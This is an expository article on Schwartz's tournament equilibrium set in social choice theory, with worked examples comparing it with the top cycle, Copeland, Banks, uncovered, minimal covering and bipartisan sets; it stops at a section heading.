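# The tournament equilibrium set: definition, properties and failures of stability

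## What should a group choose when majority preferences run in a circle?

The tournament equilibrium set is a rule for choosing among several alternatives when the only information is which of any two a majority prefers. Thomas Schwartz proposed it in 1990. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences can yield a choice for the group. Its guiding idea is that a defeat counts against an alternative only if the alternative that beat it is itself a strong contender. Schwartz designed the rule for a much older problem, which is that majority preferences can run in a circle when there are three or more alternatives.

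The difficulty does not arise with only two alternatives. Nearly all common voting rules then agree with simple majority, and May's theorem of 1952, cited in *Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, 2016), shows that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies a few weak principles. With three alternatives, suppose one voter ranks them x, y, z from best to worst, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Voters one and three prefer x to y, voters one and two prefer y to z, and voters two and three prefer z to x. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is orderly. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another one.

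The pattern is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about it in 1785. According to *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026), he proposed discarding the majority judgments with the weakest support, one after another, until the remaining ones no longer conflicted. This requires some majorities to be larger than others. In the example, all three are two to one, so no judgment is the weakest. The rules considered from here on ignore the size of majorities and use only who beats whom.

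### Tournaments

A tournament is a finite set of alternatives in which, for every pair, exactly one beats the other. Majority voting always produces one if the number of voters is odd and every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties. Tournaments also arise from sports competitions, the ranking of web pages and interactions between biological species (Suksompong, 2021, *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*).

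The order of a tournament is its number of alternatives. The dominators of an alternative a, written D(a), are the alternatives that beat a. (Some authors instead write D(a) for the alternatives that a beats.) A subtournament consists of some of the alternatives, with the results between them unchanged. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other, or equivalently, one that has no dominators. A tournament has at most one, since two would have to beat each other.

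A tournament solution is a rule that selects a nonempty set of winners from every tournament, using only who beats whom and not the names of the alternatives. Because names don't matter, the rule must sometimes select several winners. In the circle of x, y and z, renaming x as y, y as z and z as x leaves the circle unchanged. Every tournament solution must select at least one of the three, so it must select them all. A committee that needs a single winner has to break the tie another way, such as by a lottery or a chair's decision.

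A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) includes respect for the Condorcet winner in its definition of "tournament solution". Brandt and colleagues treat Condorcet-consistency as a separate property, so even a rule that always selects every alternative counts as a tournament solution under their definition.

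### Every tournament is a possible election

Replacing ballots with a tournament loses information, but McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that every pattern of pairwise preference, and so every tournament, is the majority preference of some set of voters.

The proof adds two voters for each pair of alternatives in which a is supposed to beat b. The first voter ranks a first, b second, and the others below them in some order. The second ranks the others first, in the reverse order, then a, then b. Both voters prefer a to b, but they disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. For a tournament with m alternatives, this construction uses m(m − 1) voters and gives every required majority a lead of two votes. The number of voters is even, but adding one more with any ranking makes it odd without overturning any majority.

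For five alternatives, the construction uses 21 voters, far more than necessary. Brandt and Frank (2026), in *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete*, report that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven alternatives, but not every tournament on eight. Five voters are enough for up to twelve alternatives but not for some tournaments on 22, as Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) showed in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*. For large m, the number of voters needed to produce every tournament on m alternatives grows in proportion to m/log m, so no fixed number of voters can produce all tournaments.

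Because of the theorem, much of the subject can be studied without mentioning voters. If a rule fails in some tournament, it also fails in some election. How often real electorates produce that tournament is a separate empirical question.

### An example with five alternatives

The tournament below, from *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2014), is small enough to check by hand.

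| Alternative | Beats | Dominators | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, e | c | 3 | 1 |
| b | c, d | a, e | 2 | 2 |
| c | a, e | b, d | 2 | 2 |
| d | c, e | a, b | 2 | 2 |
| e | b | a, c, d | 1 | 3 |

Three voters are enough to produce it. Let their rankings, from best to worst, be abdce, caebd and debca. All ten majorities are two to one, so here too the size of the majorities doesn't help the group choose.

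There is no Condorcet winner, because every alternative loses to at least one other. Alternative a comes closest, losing only to c. But c loses to b and d, both of which lose to a. There is even a case for e, which has only one win, because it beats b, which beats c, which beats a. The three alternatives that beat e form a circle, since a beats d, d beats c and c beats a.

### The top cycle and the Copeland rule

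Two simple rules give very different answers here. The first is the top cycle, the smallest nonempty set of alternatives whose members all beat everything outside the set. This set is unique because, given any two sets with this property, one must contain the other. Otherwise each would have a member that the other lacked, and those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) equivalently describes the top cycle as the set of alternatives that can reach every other alternative along a path of victories.

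In the example, the top cycle consists of all five alternatives. Under the first definition, a set whose members beat every outsider must contain the dominators of each of its members. If it contains a, it must also contain c, which beats a, then b and d, which beat c, and then e, which beats b. Starting from any other alternative leads to the same result. The result also follows immediately from the path description, because a beats d, d beats e, e beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which forms a cycle through all five alternatives.

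Selecting every alternative is a weak recommendation, and sometimes a bad one. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives p, q, r and s in the orders p q s r, q s r p, and r p q s. Majorities prefer p to q, q to s, s to r and r to p, so the top cycle again contains all four. It includes s even though every voter prefers q to s. Brandt and colleagues list this as one of the drawbacks of the top cycle.

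The second rule, named after A. H. Copeland, selects the alternatives with the most wins. An alternative's number of wins is its Copeland score. In the five-alternative example, a has three wins and every other alternative has at most two, so the Copeland rule selects only a.

The winners under the Copeland rule always belong to the top cycle. If k of the m alternatives form the top cycle, each of them beats all m − k outsiders, whereas an outsider can beat only other outsiders and so has at most m − k − 1 wins. The Copeland rule can also select far fewer alternatives than the top cycle contains, in this case one of five.

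### What Condorcet-consistency leaves open

Both rules are Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner forms a top cycle by itself and its m − 1 wins are more than any other alternative can have. The two rules still disagree about four of the five alternatives in the example. Condorcet-consistency gives no reason to prefer either answer, because it applies only when a Condorcet winner exists. A rule that selects the Condorcet winner when there is one and the entire set otherwise would also satisfy it.

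Five alternatives admit 1,024 different tournaments, since each of the ten pairs has two possible results. Any given alternative is the Condorcet winner in 64 of them, so 320 have a Condorcet winner and 704 have none. With ten alternatives, the share that has one drops to about 2%. These counts weight all tournaments equally, but real electorates don't produce them equally often, and Brandt and colleagues note that Condorcet winners are likely to exist in practice. The choice between Condorcet-consistent rules matters when there is no Condorcet winner, and it has to rest on grounds other than Condorcet consistency.

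One of these grounds is size. Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, call "smaller is better" a central principle in the search for new rules. A rule that returns most of the alternatives does little to help the group decide. Researchers usually apply the principle by comparing rules. If one rule's winners are always among another's, they count that in favour of the first.

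Fey (2008), in *Choosing from a Large Tournament*, considered tournaments in which a fair coin decides each pair, and found that the probability that the top cycle contains every alternative approaches one as the number of alternatives grows. The Copeland rule would select every alternative only if all the scores were equal, which is impossible with an even number of alternatives and very improbable with a large odd number. Fey warned against favoring Copeland for this reason, because in a large random tournament the best score is almost always close to the score of some alternative that is not chosen, so there is little basis for excluding that alternative.

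Coin-flip tournaments are also a severe test. *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* (Brandt and Seedig, 2016) contrasts the poor performance of several otherwise attractive rules on these tournaments with empirical findings about real preferences.

The other ground is coherence, meaning how a rule's choices from different subtournaments fit together. If e, which the Copeland rule did not select from the five alternatives, withdraws, then a has two wins, over b and d, and b also has two, over c and d, so the rule selects both. If d, which also lost, then withdraws, only the circle of a, b and c remains, and all three win. The set of winners has grown from one to three, although no voter has changed any preference and no winner has left. The outcome of an election under such a rule can therefore depend on whether losing candidates stay in the race.

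The top cycle does not have this defect, because it stays the same when alternatives outside it are removed. Its members still beat all the outsiders that remain. No smaller set can replace it, because every member of the top cycle beats every outsider. If some part of the top cycle beat all the other remaining alternatives, it would also have beaten the removed ones, and so would have been the top cycle from the start. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) combine the requirement that removing losers should not change the choice with a companion condition on enlarging the set of alternatives, and call the result stability. They regard it as the mark of robust and coherent choice.

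Stability alone is easy to achieve, since the rule that always selects every alternative is stable. It is harder for a rule to be stable while selecting few alternatives. In the example, Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set selects only a, b and c, but for more than two decades after he proposed it, nobody knew whether it had both properties.

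## How does the tournament equilibrium set pick its winners?

Under the tournament equilibrium set (TEQ), an alternative b's loss to another alternative e counts against b only if TEQ would select e from the alternatives that beat b. Schwartz came to this idea by thinking about how voters bargain.

### Bargaining among voters

Schwartz (1990), in *Cyclic tournaments and cooperative majority voting*, asks where bargaining could plausibly end up when the members of a group can make agreements with one another before they settle on an alternative. Any majority can agree to drop one alternative for another that all its members prefer. If there is no Condorcet winner, some other majority always has a reason to upset the agreement, so bargaining could go on indefinitely.

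The five-alternative example shows why some threats are weaker than others. Its three voters rank the alternatives abdce, caebd and debca, from best to worst. Suppose the group is about to settle on b. Voters two and three prefer e to b, so they could agree on e instead. But voters one and two both prefer a to b, and voter two also prefers a to e. Voter two can therefore do better by agreeing on a with voter one. Because e has no majority over b without voter two, the threat to b comes from a and hardly at all from e.

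Something similar happens whenever x and y both beat b and y beats x. The majority that prefers x to b shares at least one voter with the majority that prefers y to x, and that voter ranks y above x and x above b. So at least one party to any deal on x would prefer y.

The dominators of an alternative can also form a cycle. In the example, a, c and d all beat e, but whichever of them a majority proposes in place of e, another majority prefers one of the other two. Deciding which of the three seriously threaten e is the original problem with three alternatives instead of five, and Schwartz solves it by applying the same rule.

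A review of Schwartz's article describes three requirements that he placed on any prediction of the outcome:

- Retentiveness: the actual outcome of the bargaining must belong to the predicted set.
- Predictive strength: the set must not contain an alternative that some faction could and would eliminate by a contract, since a smaller prediction would then do.
- Inclusiveness: if the group first narrows its options to any retentive set, that set must still contain some of the alternatives originally predicted.

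Schwartz proved that TEQ is the only solution that meets all three.

The bargaining story has weak points. The dominators of e beat it with different majorities. Voters one and two prefer a and c to e, while voters one and three prefer d to e. Yet TEQ compares a, c and d by the votes of the whole group, including voters who would not join the deal. For instance, c beats a only with the help of voter three, who prefers e to both. The story also assumes that one dissatisfied voter can break a deal. This is true when majorities are two to one, but a majority of 60 to 41 survives the loss of one member, and a tournament doesn't record the size of majorities. Even if the story correctly predicts where bargaining ends, we need a further argument to show that a group should adopt that prediction as its voting rule.

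### An analogy with best responses

Retentiveness is closely related to closure under best responses in game theory. Brandt and colleagues compare the two in *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments* and trace the game-theoretic concept to Basu and Weibull (1991). A set of strategies is closed under best responses if a player who expects the opponent to stay within the set never has a best response outside it.

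Airiau's lecture slides *Introduction to Tournaments* (2009) describe the game that fits a tournament. Two players each name an alternative. A player whose alternative beats the other's gains a point and the other loses one, and neither gains anything if they name the same alternative. If y has any dominators, they are exactly the best responses to an opponent who is sure to name y. A closed set must therefore contain all the dominators of each of its members. The smallest such set is the top cycle.

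For each member y, a retentive set has to include only the dominators of y that TEQ selects, so it can be much smaller than the top cycle. Nothing in the game justifies this narrowing, because every dominator of y earns the same single point against y. The justification has to come from the bargaining story or from the idea that defeats by weak alternatives should count for less.

### The definition

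A retentive set is a nonempty set R of alternatives that contains, for each of its members a, everything TEQ selects from D(a). In symbols, TEQ(D(a)) ⊆ R for every a in R. Dickey and Terzoglou call the alternatives in TEQ(D(a)) the serious challengers of a, so a set is retentive if no member has a serious challenger outside it. A retentive set is minimal if it contains no smaller retentive set. TEQ selects every alternative that belongs to at least one minimal retentive set:

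TEQ = the union of all minimal retentive sets.

If a has no dominators, D(a) is empty and TEQ selects nothing from it, so the condition holds automatically for a. Replacing TEQ in the condition with another rule S gives the definition of an S-retentive set.

The definition of TEQ is recursive but not circular, because it applies TEQ only to smaller sets. An alternative never dominates itself, so D(a) always has fewer members than the tournament it comes from. Applying TEQ to five alternatives requires its choices from sets of at most four, which require its choices from sets of at most three, and so on down to the empty set. The recursion therefore ends, although the amount of computation can grow very quickly with the number of alternatives. The definition also determines TEQ uniquely. If two rules both satisfied it and agreed on all tournaments smaller than a given one, they would have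 the same retentive sets in that tournament and would select the same winners.

TEQ always selects at least one alternative. The set of all alternatives is retentive, because whatever TEQ selects from D(a) is in the tournament. If this set is not minimal, it contains a smaller retentive set, which may itself contain a smaller one. Since there are finitely many alternatives, this must end at a minimal retentive set, which is nonempty by definition.

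TEQ is also Condorcet-consistent. Suppose w beats every other alternative. Then D(w) is empty, so {w} is retentive. Now take any retentive set R with a member b other than w. The set D(b) contains w, which beats everything else in it. Since D(b) is smaller than the whole tournament, TEQ selects only w from it, by induction on the number of alternatives. R is retentive, so it contains w. Every retentive set therefore contains w, and {w} is the only minimal one.

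### Working out the winners

With two alternatives, one beats the other and TEQ selects it. With three, either there is a Condorcet winner or the three form a cycle. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Each alternative then has a single dominator, which is its only serious challenger. A retentive set that contains x must contain z, because z beats x, and must then contain y, because y beats z. The same reasoning applies starting from y or z, so the only retentive set is {x, y, z} and TEQ selects all three.

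This is enough for the five-alternative example, in which no alternative has more than three dominators. In *A Computational Analysis of the Tournament Equilibrium Set*, Brandt, Fischer and colleagues attribute the example to Schwartz's 1990 article.

| Alternative | Dominators | Serious challengers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | c | only dominator |
| b | a, e | a | a beats e |
| c | b, d | b | b beats d |
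| d | a, b | a | a beats b |
| e | a, c, d | a, c, d | the three form a circle |

A retentive set that contains a must contain c, the only serious challenger of a. It must then contain b, the only serious challenger of c. The only serious challenger of b is a, which is already in the set, so {a, b, c} is retentive. By the same reasoning, a retentive set that contains b or c must contain all three.

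A retentive set that contains d must also contain a, and therefore b and c. One that contains e must also contain a, c and d, and therefore b. The tournament thus has exactly three retentive sets: {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d} and the set of all five. Only {a, b, c} is minimal, so TEQ selects a, b and c.

This choice falls between those of the Copeland rule and the top cycle, but TEQ does not use an intermediate number of wins as a cutoff. Alternatives b, c and d have two wins each, and TEQ selects b and c but not d because of which alternatives they beat. Alternative b is a serious challenger of c, and c is a serious challenger of a. Alternative d also beats c, but this win does not count because b beats both c and d. The other win of d is over e, which is not a serious challenger of any alternative.

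### The contestation graph

It helps to draw the serious challenges as arrows. The contestation graph has an arrow from x to y whenever TEQ selects x from D(y). The name comes from calling x a contestation of y in this situation. Every arrow corresponds to a victory, but not every victory gives an arrow. In the example, seven of the ten victories do:

- c → a
- a → b
- b → c
- a → d
- a → e, c → e and d → e

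The three victories without an arrow are those of b over d, d over c and e over b.

A component of the graph is a group of alternatives that can all reach one another by following arrows, and that would lose this property if any other alternative were added. A single alternative can be a component. Here the components are {a, b, c}, {d} and {e}. Arrows from outside enter {d} and {e}, but none enters {a, b, c}, which is the set of winners.

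In any tournament, the minimal retentive sets are exactly the components of the contestation graph that no arrow enters from outside. Dickey and Terzoglou credit this result to Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993), whose *More on the tournament equilibrium set* studied the problems that Schwartz had left open.

The proof first restates the definition in terms of arrows. The serious challengers of y are the alternatives with an arrow to y, so a nonempty set is retentive exactly when no arrow enters it from outside. If a retentive set contains y, it also contains every alternative from which one can reach y, because following the arrows backwards from y never leads out of the set. In particular, a retentive set that contains one member of a component contains the whole component.

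Let C be a component that no arrow enters from outside. Then C is retentive. Any retentive set inside C contains some member of C, and therefore all of C, so C is minimal.

Conversely, let R be a minimal retentive set, and start at any component inside it. As long as an arrow enters the current component from another one, we move to the component where that arrow starts, which also lies in R. The walk can never return to a component it has left, because the arrows would then form a loop, making the components on it a single component. Since there are finitely many components, the walk ends at one that no outside arrow enters. That component is retentive and lies inside R, so it equals R by minimality.

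By this result, one can find the winners by applying TEQ to the dominators of each alternative, drawing the arrows, and keeping the components that no arrow enters from outside. If some alternative r can reach every other by following arrows, any such component must contain r. There is then only one, and an alternative wins exactly when it can reach r. In the example, a can serve as r because it reaches b, d and e directly and c through b. Since c reaches a directly and b reaches a through c, the winners include a, b and c. The only arrow out of d leads to e, and no arrow leaves e, so neither d nor e wins.

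### Why the graph changes when an alternative leaves

An arrow from x to y depends on all the dominators of y, not just on the result between x and y, so removing an alternative can change the arrows between the others. Dickey and Terzoglou illustrate this with four alternatives, where a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and d loses to a and c but beats b.

| Alternative | Dominators | Serious challengers | Dominators without c | Serious challengers without c |
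|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | c | none | none |
| b | a, d | a | a, d | a |
| c | b | b | – | – |
| d | a, c | c | a | a |

With all four alternatives present, the arrows are c → a, a → b, b → c and c → d. No arrow enters {a, b, c} from outside, so TEQ selects a, b and c. Although a beats d, there is no arrow from a to d because c beats both a and d.

If c leaves, a beats both other alternatives, so TEQ selects only a. The graph gains an arrow from a to d because a is now the only dominator of d, even though the result between a and d has not changed. Erasing c from the old graph would miss this arrow and leave only a → b. No arrow would then enter {a} or {d}, so d would seem to win alongside a.

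Arrows can disappear as well. In the five-alternative example, a is a serious challenger of e because a, c and d form a circle. If d leaves, only a and c dominate e, and TEQ selects only c from these two, so the arrow from a to e disappears. TEQ still selects a, b and c from the remaining four alternatives, and it selects the same three if e leaves or if both d and e leave. The Copeland rule, by contrast, went from one winner to three when d and e left. It is much harder to determine whether removing losers always leaves TEQ's choice unchanged.

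### Elementary facts about minimal retentive sets

**Distinct minimal retentive sets are disjoint.** Suppose two retentive sets overlap. For every common member a, both sets contain everything TEQ selects from D(a), so their intersection does too and is therefore retentive. If both sets are minimal, neither can contain a smaller retentive set, so each equals the intersection and the two sets are the same.

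This fact gives one precise reading of Schwartz's three requirements. TEQ's choice is retentive, because it is a union of retentive sets. It shares a member with every retentive set, because every retentive set contains a minimal one. It is also the smallest set with both properties. If C is any retentive set that shares a member with every retentive set, then its intersection with a minimal retentive set R is retentive, and so must be all of R. C therefore contains every minimal retentive set, and hence everything TEQ selects. Inclusiveness requires TEQ to take the union when there are several minimal retentive sets, because a rule that dropped one of them would have no winner in that set.

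**A retentive set with one member consists of the Condorcet winner.** If {r} is retentive and r has dominators, TEQ selects at least one of them, and that dominator must belong to {r}. But r does not dominate itself, so r has no dominators. As shown above, {r} is then the only minimal retentive set.

**No minimal retentive set has exactly two members.** Suppose {x, y} is a minimal retentive set and x beats y. If x had dominators, TEQ would select at least one of them, and it would have to be x or y because {x, y} is retentive. But x does not dominate itself, and y loses to x. So x has no dominators, which makes {x} retentive and contradicts the minimality of {x, y}.

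A minimal retentive set with more than one member therefore has at least three. Its members can all reach one another by arrows. Each arrow is a victory, so these routes are also paths of victories, which means that no member beats all the others.

Dickey and Terzoglou also prove two facts about how a retentive set relates to the alternatives outside it.

**No outsider beats every member of a retentive set.** Suppose x is outside the retentive set R and beats all its members. Take any member r. Then x is in D(r), the set of r's dominators, but TEQ selects only members of R from D(r). Call this selection S. Within D(r), S is retentive, and x is outside S and beats every member of S. This is the original situation in a smaller tournament, so the argument could be repeated forever, which is impossible because the tournament is finite.

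**Every outsider loses to at least two members of a minimal retentive set, unless the set has only one member.** Let v be an outsider. By the previous fact, some member a of the set beats v. Suppose no other member does. Then v beats every other member b, and so belongs to D(b). Everything TEQ selects from D(b) belongs to the minimal retentive set, and by the previous fact, applied within D(b), one of those alternatives beats v. That alternative must be a, so a belongs to D(b) and therefore beats b. Since this holds for every b, a beats all the other members, which contradicts what we have just seen, that no member does so.

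In the example, a and b beat d, and a and c beat e, so {a, b, c} only just meets this requirement for both d and e.

### Schwartz's conjecture

Every tournament considered so far has exactly one minimal retentive set. Schwartz conjectured that this is true of all tournaments. In terms of the contestation graph, the conjecture is that exactly one component has no arrow entering it from outside. Equivalently, any two retentive sets in the same tournament share a member. If there is only one minimal retentive set, every retentive set contains it, so any two share its members. Conversely, two different minimal retentive sets would have no member in common.

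*The Tale of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (Brandt, 2012) gives another equivalent form of Schwartz's conjecture. It concerns rules that, whenever they select an alternative a, also select every alternative they would select from the dominators of a. TEQ is such a rule whether or not the conjecture is true. The conjecture is true exactly if TEQ is the smallest such rule, meaning that its winners are always among the winners of every other such rule.

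If a tournament had two minimal retentive sets, no member of one would be a serious challenger of any member of the other. Bargaining that reached either set would stay there, and TEQ would return both. Each member of one set would still have to lose to at least two members of the other, and this condition alone rules out all small cases.

If the sets have m and n members, there are mn pairs with one alternative from each set. The members of the first set account for at least 2m defeats in these pairs, and those of the second for at least 2n. Each pair produces only one defeat, so 2m + 2n ≤ mn, or equivalently (m − 2)(n − 2) ≥ 4. The smallest total that satisfies this is eight, with four members in each set. If one set has three members, the other needs at least six. The conjecture therefore holds for every tournament with up to seven alternatives.

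Counting defeats is not enough for larger tournaments, and the conjecture that every tournament has a unique minimal retentive set turned out to be false. The definition of TEQ did not have to change, because it already allows for several such sets.

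## How do its choices compare with those of other Condorcet-consistent rules?

TEQ selects only alternatives in the Banks set. An alternative is in the Banks set if it beats all the others in some maximal transitive subset, meaning a set without cycles to which no further alternative can be added without creating one. Schwartz proved this inclusion in 1990, and it holds even in tournaments with several minimal retentive sets. TEQ's relation to two other rules, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, took much longer to work out and is still partly unknown.

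### Chains and the Banks set

A chain is a set of alternatives that we can rank so that each beats all those below it. In the five-alternative example, a, b and d form a chain because a beats b and d, and b beats d, but a, b and c do not because they form a circle. A chain is maximal if no other alternative fits anywhere in the ranking. The Banks set, which Jeffrey Banks introduced in 1985, contains every alternative ranked first in some maximal chain.

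Four of the five alternatives in the example head a maximal chain:

| Maximal chain, from the top | Why the other two alternatives don't fit |
|---|---|
| a, b, d | c forms a circle with a and b; e forms one with b and d |
| b, d, c | a forms a circle with b and c; e forms one with b and d |
| c, a, e | b forms a circle with a and c; d forms one with a and c |
| d, c, e | a forms a circle with c and d; b forms one with c and e |

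Alternative e beats only b, so the only chains it heads are e alone and e, b. Neither is maximal, because a beats both e and b and can extend either chain at the top. The Banks set is therefore {a, b, c, d}, whereas TEQ selects only a, b and c. *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2007) uses this tournament to show that the two rules differ.

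Banks studied committees that vote by amendment. The alternatives come up in a fixed order, the committee votes between the first two, and the winner of each vote goes up against the next alternative. The Banks set consists of the alternatives that can win under some order when the members look ahead and vote strategically.

Suppose the order in the example is a, b, d, c, e. If c reaches the final vote, it beats e. In the vote before that, c faces a, b or d, and the members compare the final outcomes of each choice. Keeping a would make a the winner, and keeping b would make e the winner, but a majority prefers c to either. Keeping d would make d the winner, and d beats c. So when d comes up, the members are in effect choosing between d and c, and a majority prefers d. The first vote, between a and b, doesn't affect the outcome. A chair who wants d can therefore obtain it by choosing this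 order.

The case for d depends on e, the weakest alternative. Without e, the chain d, c would not be maximal, because b beats both and could be added at the top. Only e's victory over b prevents this. The Banks set gives that victory full weight, while TEQ gives it none because e is not a serious challenger of b.

### Why every TEQ winner heads a maximal chain

*A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz* (Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues, 2011) gives a short version of Schwartz's proof. The proof is by induction on the number of alternatives, so we may assume the result holds for all smaller tournaments. Let x be an alternative that TEQ selects.

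If x has no dominators, it beats every other alternative, so it is at the top of every chain that contains it, including a maximal one.

Otherwise, x belongs to a minimal retentive set R, and R also contains the serious challengers of x, of which there is at least one. Removing x from R therefore leaves a nonempty set, which is not retentive because R is minimal. Some member y of this smaller set must then have a serious challenger outside it. That challenger belongs to R, since R is retentive, so it must be x. TEQ therefore selects x from D(y).

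The set D(y) is smaller than the whole tournament, so by the induction assumption x heads a chain that is maximal within D(y). Every member of this chain beats y, so adding y at the bottom gives another chain. We then extend this chain with further alternatives until it is maximal in the whole tournament. Any new member that beat y would belong to D(y), and we could have added it to the original chain, which was already maximal there. So y beats all the new members and ranks above them, and since x ranks above y, x is still at the top.

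In the example, D(c) consists of b and d, and TEQ selects b from it. The maximal chain in D(c) is b, d. Putting c at the bottom gives b, d, c, which is already maximal.

Chains are not part of the definition of TEQ, but the definition implies that every alternative TEQ selects heads a maximal chain. The converse fails, since d heads the maximal chain d, c, e but TEQ does not select it. The last step of the proof requires only that x be a serious challenger of some y, whether or not either is a winner, so every alternative with an outgoing arrow in the contestation graph belongs to the Banks set. Alternative d has one such arrow, to e. This places d in the Banks set but not in TEQ, because no minimal retentive set contains e.

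### The uncovered set

An alternative x covers another alternative y if x beats y and every alternative that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers. Fishburn (1977) and Miller (1980) proposed it independently.

In the example, a covers e because a beats both e and b, the only alternative that e beats. Nothing covers d, because only a and b beat it, and each loses to an alternative that d beats (a to c, and b to e). Nothing covers a, b or c either, so the uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}, the same as the Banks set.

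Equivalently, an alternative is uncovered if and only if it can reach every other alternative by a path of at most two victories. If x loses to y, then y fails to cover x exactly when x beats something that beats y, which is a path of two victories from x to y. In the example, e beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so e needs three victories to reach a.

The uncovered set always contains the Banks set. If z covers x, then z beats x and everything x beats. So z can be added to the top of any chain headed by x, and no such chain is maximal. Since Schwartz showed that the Banks set contains TEQ, every TEQ winner is also in the uncovered set.

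The uncovered set also avoids the defect of the top cycle, which can include an alternative s even though every voter prefers another alternative q to s. In that case q covers s, because any majority that prefers s to a third alternative also prefers q to that alternative. TEQ is a subset of the uncovered set, so it excludes s too.

*Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) describes the uncovered set and the Banks set in similar terms. The uncovered set is found by taking every group of alternatives in which one member beats all the others, discarding any group contained in a larger such group, and selecting the top member of each group that remains. The Banks set is found the same way, except that every subset of a group must also have a member that beats all the others in that subset, which makes the group a chain.

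The two rules agree in every tournament with up to six alternatives but can differ with seven, as in this example from *Tournament Solutions*, relabelled here. Alternatives p, q and r form a cycle, and each beats s, which beats u, v and w. These last three form another cycle. Between the two cycles, u beats p, v beats q and w beats r, while p, q and r win the other six comparisons.

The uncovered set is {p, q, r, s}, but the Banks set is {p, q, r}. Nothing covers s, because s beats u, v and w, and each of p, q and r loses to at least one of those three. A chain headed by s can contain at most two of u, v and w, because the three form a cycle. One of p, q and r beats both of those two as well as s, so it can go on top of the chain, and s is therefore not in the Banks set.

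### The minimal covering set

In the five-alternative example, b fails to cover d only because of e. Without e, b beats everything that d beats, and the uncovered set shrinks to {a, b, c}. Applying the uncovered set repeatedly to its own winners until nothing changes gives the iterated uncovered set. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt and colleagues, states that rules built this way often violate monotonicity, the principle that a winner should remain a winner if it gains victories and nothing else changes.

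In 1988, Bhaskar Dutta proposed a different remedy, the minimal covering set. A set B is a covering set if, whenever we add a single outsider x to B, some member of B covers x in the enlarged set. Dutta proved that every tournament has a unique smallest covering set.

The set {a, b, c} is a covering set in the example. In {a, b, c, d}, b covers d, because b beats both d and c. In {a, b, c, e}, a covers e, because a beats both e and b. No smaller set is a covering set, as we can show with the next rule.

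### The bipartisan set

The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two players each name an alternative, and a player wins if their alternative beats the other's. If there is no Condorcet winner, a player who always names the same alternative can lose every time, but a player can avoid an expected loss by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, and separately Fisher and Ryan, proved that in every tournament exactly one set of probabilities guarantees this. The bipartisan set consists of the alternatives with positive probability.

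In the five-alternative example, a lottery that picks a, b and c with probability one third each wins and loses equally often against each of those three. It beats d two times out of three, because a and b beat d and only c loses to it. It also beats e two times out of three, because a and c beat e and only b loses to it. No alternative beats the lottery more often than it loses to it, so the bipartisan set is {a, b, c}.

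Every covering set B contains the bipartisan set. Some lottery over the members of B guarantees no expected loss against any member of B. Any alternative x outside B is covered by some member y of B once x is added to B, so y beats x and everything in B that x beats. The lottery therefore does at least as well against x as against y, and it has no expected loss against y. This holds for every x outside B, so the lottery guarantees no expected loss in the whole tournament. Only one lottery does this, so the bipartisan set lies inside B.

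In the example, every covering set must therefore contain a, b and c, and {a, b, c} is the smallest. The bipartisan set, the minimal covering set and TEQ are all equal to {a, b, c}. Because the three rules arrive at this set in quite different ways, it was natural to ask whether their agreement was a coincidence.

### Dutta's eight-alternative tournament

Schwartz remarked in 1990 that TEQ and the minimal covering set coincided in every case he had examined. Within months, Dutta (1990) responded in *On the tournament equilibrium set* with a tournament of eight alternatives in which the minimal covering set contains all eight and TEQ contains only seven.

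The smallest tournaments on which the two rules choose differently have eight alternatives. Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, reports a computer search of all tournaments with up to ten alternatives, about ten million after he removed duplicates that differ only in the names of the alternatives.

Seedig also gives an eight-alternative tournament that has the same features as Dutta's and is easy to check. It adds an alternative t to the seven-alternative tournament above. Alternative t beats p, q, r and s, and loses to u, v and w.

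| Alternative | Dominators | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| p | r, t, u | r, t, u |
| q | p, t, v | p, t, v |
| r | q, t, w | q, t, w |
| s | p, q, r, t | t |
| t | u, v, w | u, v, w |
| u | q, r, s, w | q |
| v | p, r, s, u | r |
| w | p, q, s, v | p |

Alternative s beats u, v and w, but it is not a serious challenger of any of them, because each of the three has a dominator among p, q and r that beats all its other dominators. Starting from any of the seven alternatives other than s and repeatedly adding serious challengers leads to all seven and never to s. These seven form the only minimal retentive set, so TEQ selects them and rejects s.

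Each of the seven beats three of the others and loses to three, so a lottery that gives them equal probability breaks even against each of them. It wins against s, which beats only three of the seven. The bipartisan set therefore consists of the same seven alternatives, and the minimal covering set must contain them all. But the seven do not form a covering set, because nothing covers s. It beats u, v and w, and each of p, q, r and t loses to at least one of those three. The minimal covering set must therefore be the whole tournament.

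Here s is uncovered because no single alternative beats everything s beats. The Banks set is stricter and excludes s, again because one of p, q and r can be added on top of any chain headed by s.

Dutta did not know whether the minimal covering set always contains TEQ. Brandt showed, through a chain of results, that it would if Schwartz's conjecture were true. The conjecture turned out to be false, and in 2016 Brandt and colleagues still listed the inclusion as uncertain.

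### When the bipartisan set is smaller than TEQ

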